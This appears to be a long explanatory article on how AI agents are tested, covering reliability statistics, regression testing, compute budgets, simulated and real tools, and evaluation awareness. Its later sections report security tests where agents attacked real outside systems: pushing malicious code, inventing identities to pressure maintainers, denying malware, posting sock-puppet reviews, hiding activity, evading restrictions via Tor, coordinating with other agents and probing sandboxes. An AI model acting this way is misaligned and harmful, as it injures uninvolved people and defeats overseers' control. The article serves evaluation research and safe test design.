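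Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Claude Opus 5's success rate per run was 15 percentage points higher, but the number of tasks it solved every time, and that a business could therefore safely hand over, was more than four times as large.

Coding agents show a similar gap. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three when agents must succeed in all three runs instead of at least one. Retrying doesn't always help, though. An agent that misunderstands a refund policy, for example, will probably misunderstand it again on the next run. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not complete any task correctly in all three attempts, and the same failures tended to recur.

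These calculations assume independent runs. If all eight runs fail when the payment service is down and all eight succeed when it is up, then pass@8 and pass^8 are both 0.9, and extra attempts add nothing. Earlier runs can also affect later ones. A refund that stays in the ledger after the first run changes the task for the second, which is why Li and colleagues reset the database and tools before every attempt. The ExploitGym agents that left one another messages were not independent either, so a second agent's success might have been partly due to the first one's work.

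The smaller the difference between two agents, the more repetitions it takes to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, at the usual significance level, requires running each agent through the benchmark about nine times. A one-point difference requires 36 repetitions, or 18,000 runs per agent. A ten-point difference may show up in a single repetition, so one run per task is sometimes enough.

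### How errors build up over a long task

The formula for pass^k also applies to steps within a run. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 200 steps, this falls to about 13%.

Agents would be nearly useless for long tasks if they could never correct themselves. If an agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, its chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 61%. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, it finishes about 90% of the time. Teaching an agent to recover can therefore help as much on long tasks as making it much more accurate at each step.

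An agent can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can reverse it. It can repeat a search that returned the wrong customer, but it may not be able to get back $40 it sent to a stranger's account. Real errors are also not independent, since one misread order number can spoil every later step.

Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by what the transcripts showed, and poor recovery was the most visible problem. On average across 14 models, the main problem in 80% of failures was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as though the action had worked. For Claude Opus 5, the share was 96%. These labels describe what visibly went wrong, but the underlying cause could lie earlier in the run.

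The number of steps only partly explains the differences in success rates. Retail tasks needed 4.4 actions on average, and 59% of runs succeeded, while booking tasks needed 8.8, and 40% succeeded. But car insurance tasks needed only 4.7 actions on average and had the lowest success rate of all, at 33%.

In many of these failures, the tools do what their programmers intended. A lookup tool that receives a misspelled name should report that no such customer exists, and a payment tool should reject an order number that isn't in the database. Both would pass their unit tests. The agent fails because it guesses a different customer when the lookup finds none, or ignores the payment tool's rejection. This is the decomposition mismatch that Mirto and colleagues describe, and a tester can find it only by running the whole agent, preferably with some tool calls that fail.

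### Failures too rare to see

Suppose the shop runs its agent 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − q)^n. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5% and solve for q, which gives roughly 3/n. For 300 runs, that is 1%, since an agent that fails once in a hundred runs still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

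A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day could therefore get ten wrong each day even after a clean test. It would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so those runs would cost $150,000 to $450,000. Even then the bound holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones and the scorer catches every failure.

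Testers therefore write requests likely to provoke a failure, such as one from a customer whose two accounts contradict each other, and run them many times. They may also make a forbidden shortcut unusually easy. A few hundred runs of a well-chosen scenario can reveal behaviour that might not appear in a hundred thousand ordinary runs. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

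An agent's failure rate in such tests is not its failure rate in deployment. If the refund agent fails in 40% of runs with contradictory accounts, and one real request in 10,000 involves such accounts, these cases will cause about four failures per 100,000 requests. The shop may have only a vague idea of how common such requests are. Their frequency can also change, since a customer who discovers that contradictory accounts lead to a generous refund has a reason to create some. Rates from constructed cases are more useful for comparing two agents on the same scenarios, or for checking whether a fix worked.

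### Checking whether an agent has got worse

In a regression test of the refund function, a changed result is a warning, but an agent's results differ even when nothing has changed. Anthropic notes that teams without systematic tests cannot tell real regressions from this noise, and often learn of a decline from users who feel the agent has got worse.

Even repeated runs may not show whether a change made an agent worse. If the refund agent passed 90 of 100 runs before a change to its instructions and 84 of 100 afterwards, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 3. Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, therefore returns "inconclusive", rather than "pass" or "fail", when the runs so far don't give enough evidence to decide. The tester sets in advance how large a drop matters and how much risk of a false alarm or a missed decline is acceptable.

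Few teams could afford to run enough tests to settle it every time somebody edits a sentence in the instructions. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten points takes about 100 runs per scenario, allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. A suite of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check at the prices above.

AgentAssay reduces the number of runs needed partly through sequential testing, a method from the statistician Abraham Wald. After each run, it compares how probable the results would be if the agent's performance had declined with how probable they would be if it hadn't, and it stops once the results are much more probable under one explanation than the other. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. AISI has built a similar tool for evaluations in general, which stops collecting data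 when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports savings of 57% to 97% on public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing, which are much shorter than most agent tasks. The tool collects extra data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because testers may need to find even a single success at a dangerous task.

AgentAssay also uses more of each transcript than a pass/fail result, which reduces a long run to one bit. It turns the transcript into a short list of numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint, that describes such things as which tools the agent used and how deeply it reasoned. A statistical test then compares the fingerprints from before and after the change. Bhardwaj reports that this method had 86% power to detect regressions where pass/fail results had none.

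That gap is impressive, but a fingerprint shows only that behaviour has changed, not whether it has got worse. A refund agent that stops making a redundant lookup will have a new fingerprint and may work better, so a person still has to review the change. The evidence is also thin. Bhardwaj, the sole author, tested his own tool on three scenarios with five models. The 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, so they can't have been much like the $5 runs that motivate the method.

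AgentAssay can apply some checks to transcripts that a team has already recorded. This lets the team find old violations of a newly written rule without running the agent again, but it can't show how the agent will respond to instructions it has never received.

### How much computing the agent may use

A tester also has to decide when to stop a run, usually by setting a budget for the tokens the agent reads and writes. In AISI's summer 2026 study *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short security exercises only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. With a smaller budget, a tester would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

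A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. One of its cyber ranges takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit under 30 million tokens.

The token budget affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on the security exercises, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Measurements at a fixed, low budget therefore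 tend to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

More computing doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has just written, and correct its mistakes. The refund agent can check the ledger, but more computing won't help it determine whether a customer is lying about the kettle.

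Part of the improvement can also come from retries. A tester may spend a budget on one long run or several shorter ones, and with several runs the score starts to resemble pass@k. AISI recommends reporting results as a curve over a range of budgets. METR (2026) argues that a raw score is enough when extra spending changes little, but that a metric has to account for spending when the returns are high.

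A larger budget can reveal bad behaviour as well as ability. In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the unsanctioned message board. Some agents had budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's public products. A short test might have made the same models look less capable and better behaved.

### Which agent the result describes

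The harness can matter as much as the budget. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model Devstral-2 in their own minimal harness, it solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. In R2E-Gym, a harness with more features, it solved 34.9%. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% in the minimal harness, about half of Devstral-2's score, and 34.4% in R2E-Gym, about the same as Devstral-2. For this reason, Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page lists results for each combination of model and harness.

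Changing the harness and instructions can shift an agent's tendencies even more than its scores. OpenAI compared a production harness and instructions with the lighter, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models, and found in preliminary results that attacks on out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold with the production setup. In one passage of its report, OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness, and in another to the harness of Codex, its coding product, so it is unclear which product the figure describes.

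A hundredfold fall is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting rate. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 clean runs to confirm the lower figure, and the behaviour could still appear regularly in a product with millions of users.

The rate from the research set-up matters to a developer running the model internally, while the production rate is a better guide to what customers will see. Neither rate applies to a company that runs the same model in its own harness.

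## Why a realistic test needs working tools

The shop could test its refund agent without tools by describing the cracked kettle, asking the agent what it would do, and grading the answer. The test would cost a few cents and put nobody's money at risk, but the shop would learn little about what the agent does once it has a payment tool.

An agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. Whether it notices an error, checks a balance or tries another route depends on what its tools return, so testers can't observe these behaviors unless the tools respond. The responses also have to depend on what the agent did. If a fake database returns order 1042 whatever the agent types, testers won't find out that the agent misspelled the customer's name. Testers can also miss side effects if the environment contains too little for the agent to affect. For example, an agent that would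 open twenty customers' records can't do so in a database that holds only one.

Removing or faking a tool changes what the test measures. Usually the agent looks less able and less harmful than it is. A coding agent that can't run its code, for example, loses its best way of finding its own mistakes. But a fake payment service that accepts every request makes a refund agent look more reliable than it will be when the real service goes down. Iannillo and colleagues found that such faults cut agents' scores sharply.

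### When a fake tool is good enough

A test can use a fake tool if the fake's replies and effects match the real tool's in every respect that matters to the test. This is easy to arrange for the refund function, because the programmer knows which query the function will send and can prepare one answer. An agent may send queries that nobody prepared for, so it is harder to know in advance what the fake has to get right.

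Sometimes the tester can get an answer without carrying out the agent's action. If the shop wants to find out whether the agent will pay a refund that the policy forbids, it knows as soon as the agent requests the payment, so no money needs to move.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of government institutes with members in ten jurisdictions (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint exercise, in which participants assembled 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and gave them to two models in English and eight other languages. Every tool was synthetic, so its code imitated an action such as sending money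 without performing it. The organisers accepted some loss of realism so that no run could affect anyone outside the test.

In one type of task, a user asks the agent to send information to someone, but several contacts have that person's name. A safe agent asks the user which one they mean. A made-up contact list can test this about as well as a real one.

The exercise was mainly about method, but it also exposed some limits of fake tools. In one of the benchmarks it drew on, agents operated websites, which the organisers replaced with functions that the agents could call directly. This was practical, but an agent that calls a function doesn't have to find the right button or cope with a confusing page, so the new tasks don't test quite the same thing.

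When a failed tool call stopped a run early, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the agent would have gone on to do something harmful, so they marked the result "not applicable". For example, a refund agent that can't operate the payment tool hasn't shown that it would refuse a bad payment. In some other tasks, an agent that couldn't work its tools counted as having failed, so a safety score can partly reflect how well an agent handles tools.

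Fake tools are least useful for testing how an agent recovers from a surprise or whether it will find a route that nobody foresaw, because the author of a fake tool can include only the surprises and routes they have thought of.

### From described actions to the open internet

Testers have several options between asking an agent what it would do and connecting it to everything. The table shows what happens under each option when the refund agent requests a payment.

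| Environment | Effect of a payment request | Cost | Can the tester reset it? | Harm a run could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described action | None, because the agent only says what it would do | Very low | There is nothing to reset | None directly |
| Tool replies from a model | A second model makes up the payment service's reply | A charge for every reply | Yes, but the replies may differ next time | Almost none |
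| Copies of real applications | The ledger changes in the shop's copy | High to build, then regular upkeep | Yes, from a saved copy | Little, if nothing connects the copy to the outside |
| Real services on an allowlist | Real money moves, up to a cap | Fees, test accounts and supervision | Only the shop's own records | Wrong payments or messages through the permitted services |
| Open internet | Real money moves, and the agent can also contact anyone | Low to set up, high to supervise | Only the tester's own machines | Whatever the agent is able to do online |

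An agent's correct description of a rule is weak evidence that it will follow the rule. Asking for a description is still a reasonable way to check that the agent knows the rule. If the refund agent can't explain the refund policy, the shop needn't test it further.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares what models say with what they do. The AISI team started from a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real open-source project. They summarised the run up to just before the attack, added evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test, and gave the summary to seven models. Each model either continued the task or answered questions about it. Six of the seven often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how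 the questions are worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in three models.

In these experiments a language model wrote the tools' replies, as in the 2023 benchmark ToolEmu. A second model could play the shop's database, payment service and courier. If the refund agent unexpectedly asked the courier for a photograph of the parcel, it would get a plausible reply without anyone having written code for that request.

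The drawback is that the model's replies vary. It might give the cost of order 1042 as $40 in one run and $45 in the next, or omit a payment it had already confirmed. Seah and colleagues used tasks from ToolEmu in the joint exercise but wrote the tools by hand so that every agent would face the same conditions in every language.

Model-written replies remain useful for studying behaviour that would be dangerous with real tools. Järviniemi and colleagues could let an agent continue an attack for up to 50 turns because none of its actions reached a real computer. The method worked less well with models that recognised the simulation. In 89% of runs in a related set of simulated security tasks, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in less than 10%. In one run, Claude Opus 5 considered whether a tool's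 report of a valid security certificate was fabricated. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the July attack because the researchers couldn't be confident in the results. Among the three OpenAI models tested, newer ones were more likely to notice the simulation, so this kind of environment may become less informative as models improve.

Copies of real applications avoid this problem to some extent, because the software works. WebArena runs its own versions of a shop, a forum and other websites. OSWorld puts ordinary desktop programs inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a real one. A cyber range reproduces a whole network in a similar way. In all of these, an agent can make a mistake that nobody scripted and then have to deal with the consequences.

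The refund agent's copy would contain the shop's ticket system, customer database and payment ledger, filled with invented customers. After each run, the shop could check the entire ledger for unexpected changes and then restore a saved copy. Copies therefore suit tests that the shop wants to repeat many times. But they are expensive to build, and someone has to update them whenever the real systems change. They also leave out other organisations, such as a bank that rejects a payment overnight.

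A copy is safe only if it is separate from the outside world. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, ran an exercise in which an OpenAI model had to attack a fictional target. Irregular meant to give the model a copy to work in, and the instructions said that it had no internet access. But OpenAI reports that a configuration error had connected the test to the internet, and that the target's name happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website.

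With an allowlist, the tester lists the outside addresses the agent may contact, and the network blocks the rest. The refund agent could look up parcels on the courier's real tracking page and send small payments through the real payment service to accounts the shop owns. The shop would then see real delays and rejections, and the problems caused when another company changes its software without warning.

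But the tester can't undo what happens at someone else's service. The shop can delete its own record of an email but not the copy in the recipient's inbox. A permitted service may also have uses that the tester overlooked. In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI's agents used a shared software store as a message board. Agents may also need to download tools from GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, but anyone with an account can use it to write to strangers.

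An agent on the open internet has most of the resources of a person at a computer. The refund agent could help the customer by checking whether the kettle's maker had announced a recall. It could also post her complaint, with her name and address, on the maker's public forum.

Live web pages make a test harder to repeat, even if the agent only reads them, because the pages change. Such changes have broken tasks in AssistantBench. A shop that wants to compare two versions of its agent would do better to use copies of the pages, so that it can test both under the same conditions. The case for open access is strongest when a tester wants to know the most an agent can do, which is why AISI granted it in July 2026.

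### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

On 25 July AISI began an evaluation that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, testing seven models over 122 runs. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice in evaluations of frontier models.

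In one run, Claude Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words connected with its task and found a public software project, which it apparently took to be part of the exercise. The project belonged to real people who had nothing to do with the test. The agent created an account and proposed a change containing malicious code, attempting a supply-chain attack as a way into the range.

One of the maintainers who look after the project had to approve the change, and the agent invented several identities to pressure them. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted AISI's technical report on his blog, describes emails to both maintainers from made-up people, five file transfers, and instructions planted for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to post a favourable review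 that looked independent, and planned to wait a few minutes so that the two posts wouldn't seem coordinated. AISI says the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

The attack failed because the maintainer refused the change. One suspicious user ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases came close, and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

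AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, most of them connected with this one attack. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions over its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In that run, Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code intended for software on the range. OpenAI reports that the set-up didn't work and that there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

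AISI discovered these actions on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first one. Its general security monitoring had flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day, AISI disabled access to the models for all users, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. Such monitoring might have stopped the agent much sooner.

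The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and AISI says that none tried to. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended, but did not protect the maintainers, because the agent reached GitHub through a connection AISI had provided.

Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. Given that the classifiers were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but most of the runs under the same conditions went as intended. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the 44 runs by the five other models.

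### What the instructions left out

The task prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. It didn't specify how they could use the internet or forbid them to deceive people. AISI had not thought such instructions were clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that the prompt was in practice the main thing keeping the agents within scope, because the environment didn't enforce the boundary.

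In some runs the prompt was also wrong, because a configuration error marked the intended entry point to the range as out of scope. An agent that took its instructions literally had no permitted way to finish. AISI thinks that tasks that seem nearly impossible push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But the error doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct prompts also took unsanctioned actions.

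A clear rule against attacking would probably have prevented many attacks of this kind, but it would not be reliable enough on its own. In replays, Järviniemi and colleagues made 16 edits to a summary of the agent's earlier work to indicate that the maintainer was real and that the agent was on the live internet. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. That rule was in the summary, where it may carry less weight than it would in the tester's own instructions.

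### Nine runs in 43

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, or about 3%, with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 15%. The intervals overlap slightly, so the difference between the models is less certain than the totals of 17 actions for Mythos 5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol might suggest.

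These intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, which other agents then found and used. AISI could give each agent a fresh virtual machine, but it couldn't reset GitHub. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone out of scope partly because of another run, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals indicate. GPT-5.6 Sol's only affected run also involved a token that another agent had left behind.

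The 11% to 35% figure applies to one challenge, on two ranges, with the cyber classifiers off, so it doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would do something similar in ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to break into computers, given them a very hard task and connected them to the internet without dedicated monitoring. The refund agent has a different job, and the shop would normally leave the safeguards on. AISI says the models aren't commercially available in the configurations it tested.

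The rate can vary greatly with the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and recorded how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Two other models never did. The team designed the scenarios to resemble the incident, so these figures aren't rates for ordinary use either, but they do show that the behaviour wasn't limited to one model or one occasion.

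Most of the published evidence about the incident comes from AISI, which ran the test, and from the developers of the two models. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which METR had not published by early December 2026. The August report by Wijk and colleagues for METR covers a separate incident, the attack on Hugging Face.

### How much access a test needs

AISI said it gave agents internet access so they could download tools. The agents could have done that through a much narrower connection. The task did not require the unsanctioned actions, so it would still have been possible with those actions blocked.

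Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, says in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that a model's abilities can be measured only under conditions as close as possible to the real threat. He and others have suggested giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. A human attacker can research a target's staff, write to them and look for weaknesses in the software they use. If an agent can't do these things in a test, its score may understate what someone could achieve with the same model and an internet connection.

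Open access also revealed a behaviour that AISI hadn't been looking for. In a sealed range, Mythos 5 couldn't have written to a real maintainer, and AISI might not have thought to test whether it would. Once AISI knew about the behaviour, its researchers could reproduce it without risk to anyone by using tool replies written by a model. This was good enough for studying the problem, at least in models that didn't recognise the replies as fake.

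This is a weak justification for exposing strangers to an attack. The maintainers hadn't agreed to take part, and they, not AISI, would have suffered most directly if the malicious code had got through. After the attack on Hugging Face, security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) argued that frontier models may need fully isolated test environments. OpenAI has moved in this direction. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models.

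AISI paused its highest-risk security evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsider how it designed them. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Open internet access is no longer standard in its security tests, and staff now have to justify granting it. The new monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. AISI also said it would add checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

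Keeping access narrow takes more than a list of approved websites. An allowlist that included GitHub would have let Mythos 5 make much the same attack, unless it also limited the agent to downloading. For a cyber range, testers could instead collect the tools agents need in advance and store them inside the range, where agents could read them but not change them. An agent might still need a tool that nobody had collected, and the testers would then have to decide whether to add it or accept a lower score.

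The shop can make the same decision for each of its refund agent's tools. The courier's tracking page can be real if the agent can only read it. The payment service can be a copy in most runs, with a few small real payments to the shop's own accounts to check that the money arrives. Emails can go to mailboxes that the shop controls, so it can find out whether the agent would falsely promise a customer $40 without a real customer receiving the email.

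## When an agent misjudges whether its surroundings are real

The refund function does the same thing whether the database behind it is real or a mock, but the refund agent might notice that every customer in the database joined on the same day, conclude that it is in a test, and change what it does next.

An agent that correctly recognises a simulation may behave differently from how it would at work. It might check customers' identities with unusual care because it expects to be graded, or pay refunds freely because it assumes the money is fake. The shop then learns little about how the agent will treat its customers. An agent may also mistake the real world for a simulation. If it thinks the live payment service is a copy, it could send real money to strangers while describing the task in its reasoning as an exercise. Agents made this mistake in several security tests in 2026, and their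 actions affected real companies.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Researchers can look for it in a model's written reasoning or ask the model afterwards what it thought the task was for, and the two methods can give very different results. Järviniemi and colleagues used both on the 100 simulated security challenges they built after the July incident at AISI. In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves rather than how skilled it is, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers later asked what the task was for, it said in 45% of its answers that the task was an alignment evaluation. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and asking about the task's purpose may prompt a suspicion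 it didn't have while working.

A model can also recognise that its surroundings are artificial without suspecting that its behaviour is being tested. Hacking exercises normally take place on practice networks, so an agent may rightly think the network is fake and still assume that the testers care only about whether it captures the flag. Järviniemi and colleagues call this recognition simulation awareness, and they measure it separately from suspicion of being tested because the two can distort results in opposite directions. An agent that thinks nobody real is involved may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test overestimates its misconduct, whereas one that thinks the testers are judging its conduct may hold back, so the test underestimates it.

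In more than half of their runs, most of the eight models tested considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. Every service in these challenges was simulated, but all the models except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. Some transcripts contained both claims at different points.

Anthropic's newer models suspected they were in an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5 did. These rates all come from security challenges, so they may not apply to a refund agent, which has less reason to suspect that it is in an exercise.

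An agent that questions whether its surroundings are real can find out a surprising amount. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Researchers put it in a sandbox, blocked its access to outside networks, leaving only an internal route to language models, and told it to learn all it could about how and why they had deployed it.

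The agent identified AISI by name from traces in its network settings. A leftover username led it to the full name of the employee operating it. It also identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and worked out how AISI routes requests to models. It reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand customised models. The researchers tried to close the gaps after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information.

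The agent also inferred that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. UK AISI warns that an agent that realizes this could deliberately underperform to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing more detail may not solve the problem, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue. A shop that deletes every trace of its testers from the refund agent's database would still need to fill it with years of believable orders and complaints.

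The researchers had asked OpenClaw to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover about its surroundings, but not how often an agent would investigate without being asked. An agent occupied with an ordinary task, such as dealing with a cracked kettle, may never look. Agents in security tests explore their surroundings as part of the task, and they explore more when they get stuck.

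### Four exercises connected to the internet by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

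In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers all four incidents.

Each incident took place in a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, with the misuse safeguards off. The prompt said that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the agent could attack or where it could look for the flag. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an agent that ran out of ideas inside the exercise had plenty of time to move outside it.

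In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It attacked the real company in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied their chats and deleted an account. The agent recognised in its reasoning that the website was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise anyway because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

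Mythos 5's task was to break into another fictional company. It soon found login details that happened to give it a route to the real internet. It then set out to plant malicious code on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software, and wait for its target to install it. To open an account there, it spent hundreds of actions looking for a usable email address or phone number, and at one point searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number.

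The agent eventually published the malicious package on PyPI, which removed it within the hour. By then, fifteen outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One system leaked its login details, which the agent used to enter that company's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

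Early on, Mythos 5 had noticed that PyPI's bot protection resembled that of the real internet. It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then decided it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic, one of the model's reasons was that the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for a scripted part of the exercise.

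The third model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine, set to run for 24 hours, shut down in the middle of the task. While looking for the machine, the agent reached the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating over whether this internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, so it assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

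The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its target by changing a network setting. It realised the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it explored its surroundings and got into an outside party's machine, where it gained administrator access, collected more login details and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent ran out of tokens.

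This model never described its environment as simulated. It usually treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone outside the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

Two of the four models, Mythos 5 and the research model, misjudged whether the internet was real. Opus 4.7 was right about that but wrong about having permission, and Opus 4.6 was wrong about whose machines it had found. A tester who checks only whether an agent can tell a simulation from reality would miss the other two mistakes.

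### Restarting a run with edited evidence

An agent's written reasoning doesn't show whether it affected the action that followed. To find out, Anthropic used resampling. Researchers choose a point in a run's transcript, edit the text before it, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it takes the action in question. Continuing from the unedited transcript gives a baseline. This works because the model's only record of the run is the text it is given.

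A shop could test its refund agent the same way. It would stop the transcript just before the payment, add a line saying the customer had already received her $40, and see how often the agent paid her again.

In unedited replays, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. When researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the rate was about 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to 0%.

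The drop to 23% understates the notice's effect, because nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. Attempts to change data, bypass logins or scan the system fell from about 21% to 2%. The published percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If that was the number, the difference between 69% and 67% is a single replay.

More evidence that the company was real would hardly have helped, because Opus 4.7 already thought it was. The model had not considered whether it had permission, and it raised that question in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it acknowledged every time that its actions weren't permitted.

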